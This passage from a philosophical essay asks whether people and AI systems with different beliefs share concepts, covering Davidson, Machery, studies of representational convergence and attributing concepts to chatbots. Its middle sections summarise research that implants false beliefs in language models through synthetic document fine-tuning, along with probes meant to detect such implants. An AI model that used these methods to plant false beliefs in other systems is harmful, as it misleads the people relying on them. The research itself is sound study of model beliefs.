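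Children and people from very different cultures raise the same problem for the syntactic theory. If they don't make the inferences in the S-generalisations, it can't classify their states any better than a psychology of contents can. Aydede also argues that psychologists could hardly discover syntactic laws without first describing people by content. In Stich's own experiment, for example, we understand Mrs T's reply as an inference only because we take "he" to mean McKinley.

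Aydede's main conclusion is that if these problems make contents unfit for science, they make Stich's formulas unfit too. Both could still be unfit, but he also considers how someone who defines mental states by their roles might make them shareable. She could define them using only generalisations that hold of nearly everyone. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would then help to define a state, but an inference to "neurotic" that only Aydede made would not. He suggests also leaving out widespread inferences that people could easily have lacked. Most people infer that a tiger is dangerous, for example, but we can easily imagine the same people having grown up without that belief.

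This is a promising way to define types that many people share, but it works by selecting inferences they have in common. It also excludes Mrs T, which at least agrees with what most people say about her.

Fodor gave Stich a different answer. As Devitt explains, Fodor thinks psychological laws are about contents, while the mechanisms that make the laws true are computational. Similarly, it is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. Genes explain how this happens, but the law is about height. Devitt objects that the laws of the mind simply are the laws of mental processes, so Fodor can't assign them to separate levels. If Fodor is right, though, the breeder and the islander may carry out very different computations and still fall under one law about people who believe that a dangerous dog is near. The law would cover both of them only if their beliefs had the same content.

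The philosopher Susan Schneider holds that people can fall under the same psychological laws even if their mental symbols differ. According to a review of her book *The Language of Thought*, she classifies these symbols by their total computational role, because she thinks psychology would otherwise miss generalisations. The reviewer thinks it is far too early to settle how to classify them. Critics object that people could not share symbols classified this way. *On Individuating LOT Symbols* reports her reply that cognitive science also has laws about broad content, which don't range over symbols. A similar division helped with the Lois Lane case, where reference supports generalisations about many people and symbols explain what is peculiar to one.

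### Making sense of someone

Stich quotes Quine's description of indirect quotation as "an essentially dramatic act", in which we imagine ourselves in someone else's state of mind and say what we would say then. Quine thought we do the same when we attribute beliefs, even to a mouse. Stich concluded that such attributions have no place in science. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett viewed them more favourably. On their view, known as *interpretationism*, a person believes roughly what a well-informed interpreter would attribute to her to make the best sense of everything she says and does.

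According to Dennett, an interpreter works out what a person ought to believe and want, given her situation and needs, and predicts that she will act rationally. If this method predicts her behaviour reliably, she has those beliefs and desires. She need not have a separate item in her brain for each of them, because an attribution summarises a pattern in her behaviour as a whole. Bogdan takes a related view of everyday psychology, describing it as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design for the mind.

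If this is right, the three people at the gate need not have matching symbols or conceptual roles. The interpreter says in her own words that each believes a dangerous dog is there, and what she says is true if it fits the rest of what each person does. Two interpreters may choose different words, which Davidson compared to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

Davidson was especially interested in how an interpreter could begin to understand someone whose language she didn't know. Malpas explains the main problem in *Davidson's Holism*: what a speaker says depends on both what he means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose a stranger points at a fox and says "hund". His word may mean "dog", in which case he has mistaken the fox for a dog, or it may cover both animals, in which case he is right.

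Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and that most of his beliefs are true, which in practice means that she agrees with them. She then looks for the meanings of his words that best fit this assumption. She can still find that he is wrong about some things, but if she took him to be wrong about nearly everything, she would have no reason to think she had understood him.

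Charitable interpretation requires a good deal of agreement. If an interpreter agrees with each of two people on 90% of some set of yes-or-no questions, the two must agree with each other on at least 80% of them. But they could agree much less on any one subject. The phobic may agree with her about furniture, weather and arithmetic and disagree with her about most things to do with dogs.

The generalisations may also hold only because the interpreter attributes beliefs and desires that fit them. Suppose the phobic says that a dangerous dog is behind the gate, and then opens the gate. The interpreter may decide that he didn't believe what he said, or that he wanted to conquer his fear more than he wanted to avoid a bite. If she always adjusts her interpretation in this way, nobody can be a counterexample. Similarly, a teacher who marks on a curve will find the same average mark every year,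 however much her students have learned.

Interpretationists can reply that an interpreter has to make sense of many actions at once and often has to commit herself in advance. She hears the islander read out the sign, attributes a belief to him, and predicts that he will leave the gate shut. He might open it, and if her predictions kept failing, she could keep each attribution only by making less sense of the rest of his behaviour. This reply seems right, and it means that the success of everyday psychology is a real fact about people. But charity doesn't explain that success. The islander is predictable because he has learned what dogs do and because bites hurt, and both would be true even if nobody ever interpreted him. So an interpreter who relies on charity assumes broad agreement, and her successful predictions give us some reason to think that the assumption is correct.

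In his later work Davidson relied more on what he called *triangulation*, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. Malpas regards this as a development of charity and arguably the central idea of Davidson's later writings. If two people react to a dog and each notices the other's reaction, this helps to settle that they are thinking about the dog rather than, say, the noise it makes. Triangulation gives charity a firmer basis than the interpreter's own opinions. It also means that interpretationism doesn't really do without shared contents, but replaces matching items in people's heads with a common world that the interpreter and the speaker can both think about.

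### Is "concept" a scientific term?

Machery (2010), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, draws on psychology to challenge publicity, arguing that people usually have several concepts of the same thing. Someone might have a prototype of a dog, a set of remembered dogs and a causal theory of dogs. Many psychologists would call these parts of one concept. Machery counts any two of them as separate concepts if bringing one to mind doesn't make the other easier to bring to mind, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats neither as overriding the other.

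For example, Machery and Selja Seppälä asked people whether tomatoes are, in a sense, a fruit, and whether, in a sense, they are *not* a fruit. They asked similar questions about other things, such as whether whales are fish. Between 20% and 80% of people accepted both claims, depending on the pair. Machery suggests that these people used a theory of tomatoes to answer one question and a prototype to answer the other, though he grants that other explanations are possible.

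Machery also relies on evidence about how people extend what they know to new cases. Some findings fit the view that people judge by similarity to typical examples. But when landscapers, taxonomists and park workers were asked about trees, they often reasoned about what might cause them to have a certain property. Machery thinks that prototypes, remembered examples and theories contain different kinds of information, often take part in different processes, and share few scientifically interesting properties. He concludes that "concept" doesn't name a *natural kind*, a class whose members share many important properties because of some underlying cause. He proposes that psychologists drop the word, since he thinks it does more harm than good in their field.

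Machery's critics think that prototypes and theories may still form a useful group. In *Theoretical indispensability of concepts*, Weiskopf argues that science often groups things by function, and that the category of concepts captures similarities among creatures that are otherwise very different. He adds that vision may use prototypes too, so a psychologist who spoke only of prototypes would miss the difference between those used in vision and those used in thought. In his review of Machery's book *Doing Without Concepts*, Rey finds that the evidence falls far short of supporting the drastic conclusion that psychology should do without concepts.

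Even if Machery is right that psychologists should stop using the word "concept", it doesn't follow that people never think the same thing. He uses the word for bodies of information, and says himself that philosophers don't. They use it for whatever enables people to have beliefs and desires about something, and it is concepts in this sense that different people must be able to share. Fodor could therefore still ask whether two people can both want water, even if psychologists stopped using the word.

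Machery makes one claim that conflicts directly with publicity. His tests for separate concepts apply only within one person's mind, and he doubts that psychology needs a test for whether two people have the same concept, because such a test seems to him to explain nothing. Much of the psychology of concepts supports him. People are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, a finding that Stich also discusses in *A Content Theory of Belief*. The underlying generalisation can be within-person, namely that people are quicker to classify whatever they themselves find typical. Someone who grew up on a poultry farm might be quicker with chickens and still fit this generalisation.

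This is harder to apply to the gate. The phobic may be drawing on a memory of the Alsatian that bit him, the islander on a theory he got from books, and the breeder on both a theory and memories of many dogs. If psychology had only Machery's three categories, it would put the phobic and the islander in different groups, although they leave the gate shut apparently for the same reason. To group them together, we have to mention that the phobic's memory and the islander's theory are both about dogs. Machery's own definition allows for this, because he defines a concept of *x* as a certain kind of body of information about *x*, and when he compares different people's concepts of dogs, *x* has to be the same for all of them.

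## Do separately trained AI systems share concepts, and do generalisations carry over between them?

Nobody can look inside the breeder and the islander to compare how they represent dogs, or give one of them a single new belief without changing anything else. Researchers can come close to doing both with artificial neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight in a network (the strength of each connection between its units) and every activation (how active each unit is on a given input). They can also train two copies of one network to disagree about how hot an oven should be for a cake. Researchers can therefore use experiments to study some of the questions that philosophers have discussed through the examples of Aristotle and Twin Earth.

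### The claim that networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one network works with pictures and another with text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, it would help those who want psychology to rely on similar concepts, because thinkers with very different experiences would end up with similar concepts as long as they learned enough.

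Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the original test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave 1,024 pictures to 17 vision models and the matching captions to 12 language models, then compared the 204 pairs of models. They found two flaws in the usual way of scoring similarity. Networks with more units in each layer look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of scoring high by chance. To correct for both flaws, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

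Much of the convergence then disappeared. On a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on a different measure, which compares nearest neighbours. This measure takes the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to a given picture and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the matching caption, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10 out of 1,023). Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

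You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement isn't confined to close neighbours. They joined up all 1,024 items in each network using the shortest possible set of links, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This overlap also tended to increase with the size of the models. They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely the two networks agreed about its length:

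weight = exp(−|ln(*a*/*b*)| / τ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lengths, each rescaled to suit its own network, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If τ is 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other gets a weight of about 0.39. At that setting the networks kept 35% of their original score for links and 39% for neighbours, and when τ was 0.01 they kept less than 6% of either score. Any stricter test lowers the scores, but this one also reduced the advantage of large models over small ones, which a stricter test need not do.

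So the networks share some structure, though less than the correlation of distances that Laakso and Cottrell proposed would require. That may be enough for some psychological generalisations. To predict who will leave the gate shut, we might only need to know that a thinker groups this dog with things that bite, not exactly how far apart the thinker places the dog and a wasp. But, as in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, the researchers did the matching themselves, so the result doesn't show that the networks' states are *about* the same things.

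### What 162 vision models have in common

A high similarity score doesn't show what two networks have in common. To find out, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and reduced each model's pattern of similarities to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number. One might give high numbers to food, for example, and another to anything red.

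They then paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners in the other 161 models. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match in every other model. The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Even repeated analyses of a single model typically matched at only about 0.84, so the top score is better than it looks. Random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from learning and isn't already present in the photographs.

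For each of 1,059 of these dimensions, people looked at the highest-scoring photographs and said what the photographs had in common. They found no common theme for 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, but for only 4% of the most widely shared ones. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of thing they showed, either alone or together with how it looked. Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76) and at predicting activity in a visual area of macaques' brains (0.74).

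This comes closer to showing shared reference than any other work on convergence. If photographs of food reliably produce a high value on some dimension in most of the networks, then food is causing a particular state in each of them, which is roughly what Fodor thinks a concept needs in order to refer to food. It isn't quite enough, because the dimension could be responding to plates instead of food. The networks also differ a great deal, since the dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the shared ones did.

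People who believe in universal representations tend to regard such differences as mistakes that better training would remove. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. *Umwelt* is a biologist's word for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. Bees, for example, can't see red but do see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, and a bigger brain and more experience wouldn't give them human vision. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems develop similar representations only where their senses, tasks and surroundings make similar demands on them. Where the demands differ, they expect the representations to differ in systematic and useful ways. They allow that some representations might be universal, and suggest that nearly every animal needs some way of registering a solid obstacle.

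The results from the vision models are ambiguous. People could make nothing of most of the unshared dimensions, which suggests noise, but people might also fail to understand dimensions that represent something real. On the other hand, Mahner and colleagues compared networks with the same design and training pictures but different tasks. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most with other models, and the one trained to clean up noisy images shared the least. Differences in design, size and accuracy had no reliable effect. This is roughly what Bosch and colleagues would expect. It also means that the convergence may partly reflect the choice of models, since, as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge, most of them perform tasks that people find useful.

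### Similar insides, different answers

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested whether two networks with very similar representations also behave alike. They used *robust* networks, which are hard to fool. These are trained on pictures altered in ways that a person would hardly notice but that can make an ordinary image classifier mistake one thing for another. Jones and colleagues had found in 2022 that robust networks have very similar representations, and concluded that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all".

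Klabunde and colleagues confirmed on four measures that networks' representations become more similar as robustness increases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though this didn't reliably happen on two smaller collections. But when they compared the networks' answers on ordinary photographs, the more robust networks agreed with one another less. On the measures of overall similarity, two networks' representations were slightly more alike for the pictures they disagreed about than for the pictures they agreed about.

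Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns a representation into an answer such as "retriever". When they retrained that layer, the networks' answers became more alike. Similarly, a person's representation of a dog doesn't affect what they do at the gate until something connects it with a decision. Similar representations are therefore not sufficient for a shared generalisation about behaviour. They are not necessary either, since Laakso and Cottrell's colour-sorting networks could behave alike without them.

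Networks can also differ in where they represent the same things. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two language models that write computer code. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, he looked for units that were active whenever the construct appeared but not when the same word appeared in, say, a comment. The constructs with the largest share of such units were largely the same in both models, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But one model represented the constructs most distinctly around its 17th to 19th layers, and the other in its 6th and 7th. If people's brains differ this much, we shouldn't expect to find out whether two people share a concept by looking in the same place in both brains.

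### When one thinker's categories translate into another's

These experiments show that some concepts tend to match, but they don't explain when a match is guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice wants to be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She doesn't know what Bob's variable is. The answer depends on two conditions:

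- **Mediation:** once we know the value of the variable, either observation tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough, by itself, to work out the value of the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, since each is meant to explain how the observations are connected. If Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, they call it a *natural latent*, and it is then a function of Bob's variable, whichever variable Bob uses.

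Here is an informal proof. Alice can work out the value of her variable from either observation alone, so that value is something the two observations have in common. By mediation, Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the value of hers. The converse also holds. Bob could use either observation as his hidden variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of each only if she can work it out from either observation alone.

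For example, suppose that the animal behind the gate is equally likely to be a dog or a goose. Alice and Bob can hear it and can see a footprint. Dogs bark or growl, geese honk or hiss, and each kind of animal leaves large or small prints, with every alternative equally likely. Both of them therefore give these probabilities:

| | Large paw | Small paw | Large webbed foot | Small webbed foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
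| Bark | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Growl | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Honk | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Hiss | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Alice's variable has two values, "dog" and "goose". It satisfies redundancy, because a growl or a paw print is enough to show that the animal is a dog. It also satisfies mediation, because once she knows it is a dog, the size of the print doesn't help her predict whether it will bark or growl.

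Bob divides animals into barkers, growlers, honkers and hissers, and has no general category of dogs. His categories satisfy mediation, since anyone who knows that an animal is a growler knows what sound it makes. As the theorem requires, we can translate his categories into Alice's: barkers and growlers are dogs, and the rest are geese. But we can't translate hers into his, because a dog might be either a barker or a growler. If his categories also satisfied redundancy, the translation would work in both directions, and his categories would differ from Alice's only in name.

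This would let a psychologist say, in Alice's words, that Bob thinks a dog is behind the gate, but she couldn't predict from that what he will do. If Bob is terrified of growlers and fond of barkers, no generalisation about people who think a dog is behind the gate will describe him well. Alice's variable is implicit in his, but he may never use it to make a decision.

The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, and people with idiosyncratic beliefs often make different ones. The translation still works if Bob thinks that barkers make bad pets, because he and Alice need to agree only about the sounds and the prints. But if he thinks that an animal's sound has nothing to do with its feet, and gives each of the sixteen combinations in the table a probability of 1/16, he has no connection to explain. He then needs no hidden variable, so nothing in his thinking has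 to correspond to "dog".

Wentworth and Lorell allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The second 1,000 tosses nearly always reveal which side was more common in the first 1,000. On average they leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. Someone who knew the coin's exact bias would therefore have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common. The predictions, however, still have to be identical.

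To apply the theorem to the people at the gate, we would have to find two observations for which they all have the same expectations. The phobic and the breeder disagree about how often a dog that growls will bite, so growls and bites won't work, but growls and paw prints might. The islander has never heard a growl, so we would need another pair for him. Fodor could also point out that Alice and Bob already have a lot in common if they must divide the world into the same two observations before they start.

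### A model that bakes cakes at 450°F

We could test which generalisations still apply when beliefs differ by changing one of a thinker's beliefs about a familiar thing. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did something very similar in *Believe It or Not*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model from Meta, one of 24 false beliefs at a time, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Whether a language model really has beliefs is a separate question, and they used the word for information that a model applies widely, defends when challenged, and represents internally much as it represents what it learned in the ordinary way.

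They compared three methods. The simplest put the false claim in the model's instructions. The second directly edited the weights that seemed to store the fact. The third, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Then they tested how far each belief had spread. They had the model write code for a smart oven, make a web page with a recipe, and answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries that didn't mention the baking temperature. They also asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. After training on the documents, the model usually answered in line with the implanted belief in all these tests, except when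 the belief was absurd. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the correct inverse square law, even changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones like the question about maintenance. The trained model usually kept the more plausible beliefs when Slocum and colleagues told it that it had learned something false, or had another model argue with it over four turns.

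A strict holist would say that the altered model has a new concept of cakes, along with new concepts of ovens, bakeries and much else. But the simplest description of its behaviour is that it has the old concepts and one new belief. Both before and after the change, if the model thinks that cakes should bake at a certain temperature, it sets the oven to that temperature, so a single generalisation covers both cases. The altered model also seems to disagree with people about cakes rather than to be talking about something else. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the same belief in a different model, Qwen3-32B, its written reasoning included the point that 350°F was common advice before it settled on 450°F.

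This doesn't refute holism. A moderate holist like Jackman would expect one changed belief to leave the concept unchanged, and Pessin could say that the old and new concepts are so similar that the difference has no practical effect. But it does count against the fear that changing one belief makes a thinker unpredictable in our terms. We can state the altered model's new belief in a short English sentence and use it to predict the model's answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

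### Where the generalisations fail

The other two methods produced something less like a belief. After direct editing, the model often answered in line with one part or consequence of the false claim but failed to connect it with the rest, much as Mrs T could say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead. When the false claim was only in its instructions, the model applied it widely but often gave it up under pressure. In that case, the model fitted the generalisation that whoever believes P acts on P, but not the generalisation that whoever believes P defends it when challenged.

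Even training on documents left some beliefs half formed. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. When we generalise about beliefs, we assume that acting on a claim, asserting it and defending it go together. They didn't in this model, so there may be no good answer to what it believes about gravity.

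Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. The probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, again except for the absurd claims. In a harder test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible, which were all of the false claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting the others doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected that instead.

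### One model, any belief

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe whatever they told it. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about false claims, and put the relevant claim between special markers before each document. They then put a claim the model had never seen between the markers and asked it questions. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention having been given it. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

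The new claims could be about almost anything, so this is a test of generalisations with a variable in them, such as "whoever believes P reasons as if P". However, Sutradhar and Roger define a model as believing something when it behaves as if it does, so no experiment could disprove the link between belief and behaviour. Their evidence from inside the model is more informative. They used a technique that converts a model's activations into words, and counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" came up. These words came up often when the original model was given a false claim, but hardly ever when the trained model was. On the other hand, the trained model gave up its beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on one claim each.

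They also found that scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change noticeably, whether a model had been trained on one false claim or on thousands. But the models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river called the Ondari. This is the sort of spreading change that holists talk about, since a false belief about one subject has no logical bearing on whether Hogwarts exists, but the training method is the more likely cause. Training a model on thousands of invented documents presented as fact may well make it more likely to treat other inventions as real, and the model trained on many different claims kept most of its ability to tell the difference.

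Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends in two models from other developers, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. So at least one generalisation about how beliefs form and affect answers carries over between separately trained systems, and it can be applied without first showing that their representations match. The generalisation does depend on what else a system believes. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim beforehand predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. Similarly, a person who had never baked would presumably be easier to convince about the cakes than a pastry chef.

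## Can human concepts be attributed to an AI system whose understanding differs from ours?

Slocum and colleagues' cake model mostly behaved as we would expect from its implanted belief. But it had never tasted a cake or felt the heat of an oven. Someone could use that belief to predict the model's behaviour and still doubt that it had the concept CAKE, or any other human concept.

A fourth thinker in the garden gate example could be a chatbot that a delivery company uses to direct its couriers. A customer has left a note about a dangerous dog in the garden, and the chatbot tells the courier to keep the gate shut and leave the parcel outside. A chatbot can't be bitten, so the generalisation about those who want not to be bitten doesn't cover it. A slightly different generalisation might: *whoever believes a dangerous dog is behind the gate, and wants nobody to be bitten, tries to keep the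 gate shut.* This presumably covers the breeder. It also covers the chatbot, but only if the chatbot can want things and have beliefs about dogs.

### A chatbot that has never had a headache

The philosopher Patrick Butlin discussed a similar system in 2021, a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Could it understand someone who types "I have a headache"? Butlin distinguishes three ways in which two concepts can differ. Their *content*, as he uses the word, is what they refer to. They have the same *cognitive significance* if it is obvious to the thinker that they refer to the same thing, which was not obvious to Lois Lane about her two concepts of Superman. Third, each concept comes with its own *conception*.

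A chatbot's conception of headaches would be very unlike a patient's, because it might know more than most patients about causes and treatments but would never have had a headache. Burge's patient, by contrast, knew how arthritis felt but had the textbook facts wrong. The islander is closer to the chatbot, because he too learned what he knows about dogs from words.

To have any concepts, the chatbot would need to represent things such as skin and headaches, and to recombine what it represents. Someone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot to meet this condition. It has to deal with a swollen ankle as well as a swollen abdomen, and when a patient reports a rash, it should be able to suspect shingles and choose questions that test that suspicion.

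Philosophers have several explanations of how people with different conceptions can refer to the same thing, and Butlin argues that each of them applies to chatbots. One is deference. Suppose a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and calls a mark made with a marker pen a tattoo. If the user corrects it and it changes how it uses the word, it has deferred to the user, much as Burge's patient deferred to his doctor. Another is the Schroeters' account of representational traditions, which the chatbot would join by automatically connecting its own concept with a patient's word "headache". Third, Fodor and Millikan allow a thinker to track a thing through what other people say. A state that becomes active when patients say they have headaches therefore tracks headaches, although it makes mistakes, as people do.

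Butlin expects cognitive significance to cause no special difficulty. If Prosser is right that people who share a word usually share a way of thinking of what it refers to, a person and a chatbot that share a word usually should too.

### Red, pain and Helen Keller

Some philosophers believe in *phenomenal concepts*, which only someone who has had a certain kind of experience can possess. If HEADACHE is one of them, a chatbot that feels nothing cannot acquire it through any amount of conversation.

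Butlin replies with an argument from the philosopher Derek Ball. It uses Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who knows all about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. If English speakers can acquire the concept expressed by "red" from one another, Mary has it before she leaves the room, so a person can have it without having seen red. A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that "red" expresses two concepts and that Mary has only the ordinary one. But suppose Mary, still in her room, and someone outside both say that seeing red is a conscious experience. The defender must then hold that they express different thoughts, that the person outside has two concepts for one word, or that the person outside also lacks the phenomenal concept.

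Butlin finds all of these options unattractive. The middle one doesn't seem so bad, given that Peter had two concepts for the name "Paderewski". But Butlin doesn't need to refute it, because even if there are phenomenal concepts, Mary and the chatbot could have the ordinary concept, and that seems to be enough to understand "rashes are typically red".

He also mentions Helen Keller, who understood English, and the athlete Zion Clark. Reading the word "kick" activates areas of people's brains that control the legs, but Clark, who was born without legs, can understand a report that somebody kicked a penalty. These examples show that a person can lack one source of experience and still have the concept. But Keller could still touch things and feel pain, while a chatbot lacks every source of experience, and Butlin admits that its conception would differ from most people's more than Keller's or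 Clark's did. So his view rests mainly on social externalism, and the examples only make it easier to accept.

Some generalisations apply only to thinkers who have certain experiences. "People with a headache who think a tablet will cure it take the tablet" will never apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot never has a headache. But "whoever thinks a patient has a headache, and wants to relieve it, suggests a painkiller" might well apply, since it requires only a concept that refers to headaches.

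### Why GPT-3 didn't qualify

Butlin did not extend this conclusion to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. He thinks that what a system's states represent depends on what information the system needs to perform its function. A medical chatbot's function is to help sick people, so it needs information about rashes and headaches. GPT-3's function was to produce likely continuations of a text, and Butlin argued that it needed only information about words to do this.

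People used GPT-3 for other things, such as answering trivia questions, but Butlin counted only a *proper* function, meaning one that shaped the system when its makers built it. Propping a door open with a brick doesn't make the brick a device for holding doors. Even if GPT-3 could name the king of England who came immediately before John, Butlin thought this could be because it represented sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common.

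There are two reasons to doubt that this argument excludes current models, and one applies even to a system trained only to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers could nevertheless use probes to tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When they altered the internal state that represented a particular square, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. It apparently predicted moves by keeping track of the board.

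Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts words from the fact that its developers trained it to predict them. They also report later evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. Othello is also a very small domain with fixed rules. So the Othello-GPT experiment shows that prediction can produce states that are about more than words, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had such states for skin or dogs.

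The other reason is that developers now follow training on prediction with further training on human judgements of the model's answers. According to Millière and Buckner, this answers Butlin's argument, because the further training selects internal states for their contribution to accurate answers about the world. This training changes the model's weights, so it gives the model a proper function in Butlin's sense.

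The answer is even more convincing for models that developers train to act. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into smaller ones, write programs, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. If such a model is rewarded in training for programs that work, the training will favour states that track what is wrong with the program. Butlin himself argued in 2025 that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably can.

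Butlin's reason for excluding GPT-3 therefore doesn't exclude today's models in general. It may still apply to particular subjects, because training a model to repair programs gives it functions to do with programs but not with dogs. Training on human judgements covers many more subjects, but it rewards what the judges *think* is accurate, so if they share a misconception about dogs, it will favour repeating it. A defender of Butlin could say that the resulting states track what people say about dogs rather than dogs themselves, although the two usually match.

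### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) also explains an AI system's contents by facts outside the system, but it relies mainly on causes. In its example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application after a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know why "550" is about her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but these don't explain why. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program for guessing people's politics or favourite films.

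On this view, the number is a credit score because developers trained the network to match scores that human assessors had given to real people. Cappelen and Dever call their theory *de-anthropocentrised* externalism because they think existing theories of reference contain features that apply only to humans, which we should remove. One of their principles is that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. By this principle, a chatbot's concept could refer to dogs because dogs, through people who wrote about them, caused most of the text from which it learned about dogs. The islander's books connect him with dogs in much the same way.

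### Are a chatbot's words meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this whole approach. They argue that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

They defend the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would say that Sita's statement was false, so "bat" must have meant the animal, because that is what she intended. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal, rather than a thought about cricket, led her to say the word.

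They support the second premise by arguing that nothing in a language model could fill this role. The model converts text into numbered pieces, or *tokens*, which often don't match meaningful units. They say it uses the same string of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same kind of network can also process images or proteins, and they see no way for it to encode that its numbers stand for words.

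The point about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a word enters the network as a fixed string of numbers, which each layer then updates using the words that came before. The model can therefore represent "bat" differently after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. If that representation leads it to write "bat", the model seems to have something very like Sita's unconscious intention.

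There is also evidence that models connect such states with things in the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in one of Anthropic's models that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge constantly, even when asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The pattern also responds to other bridges, though less strongly.

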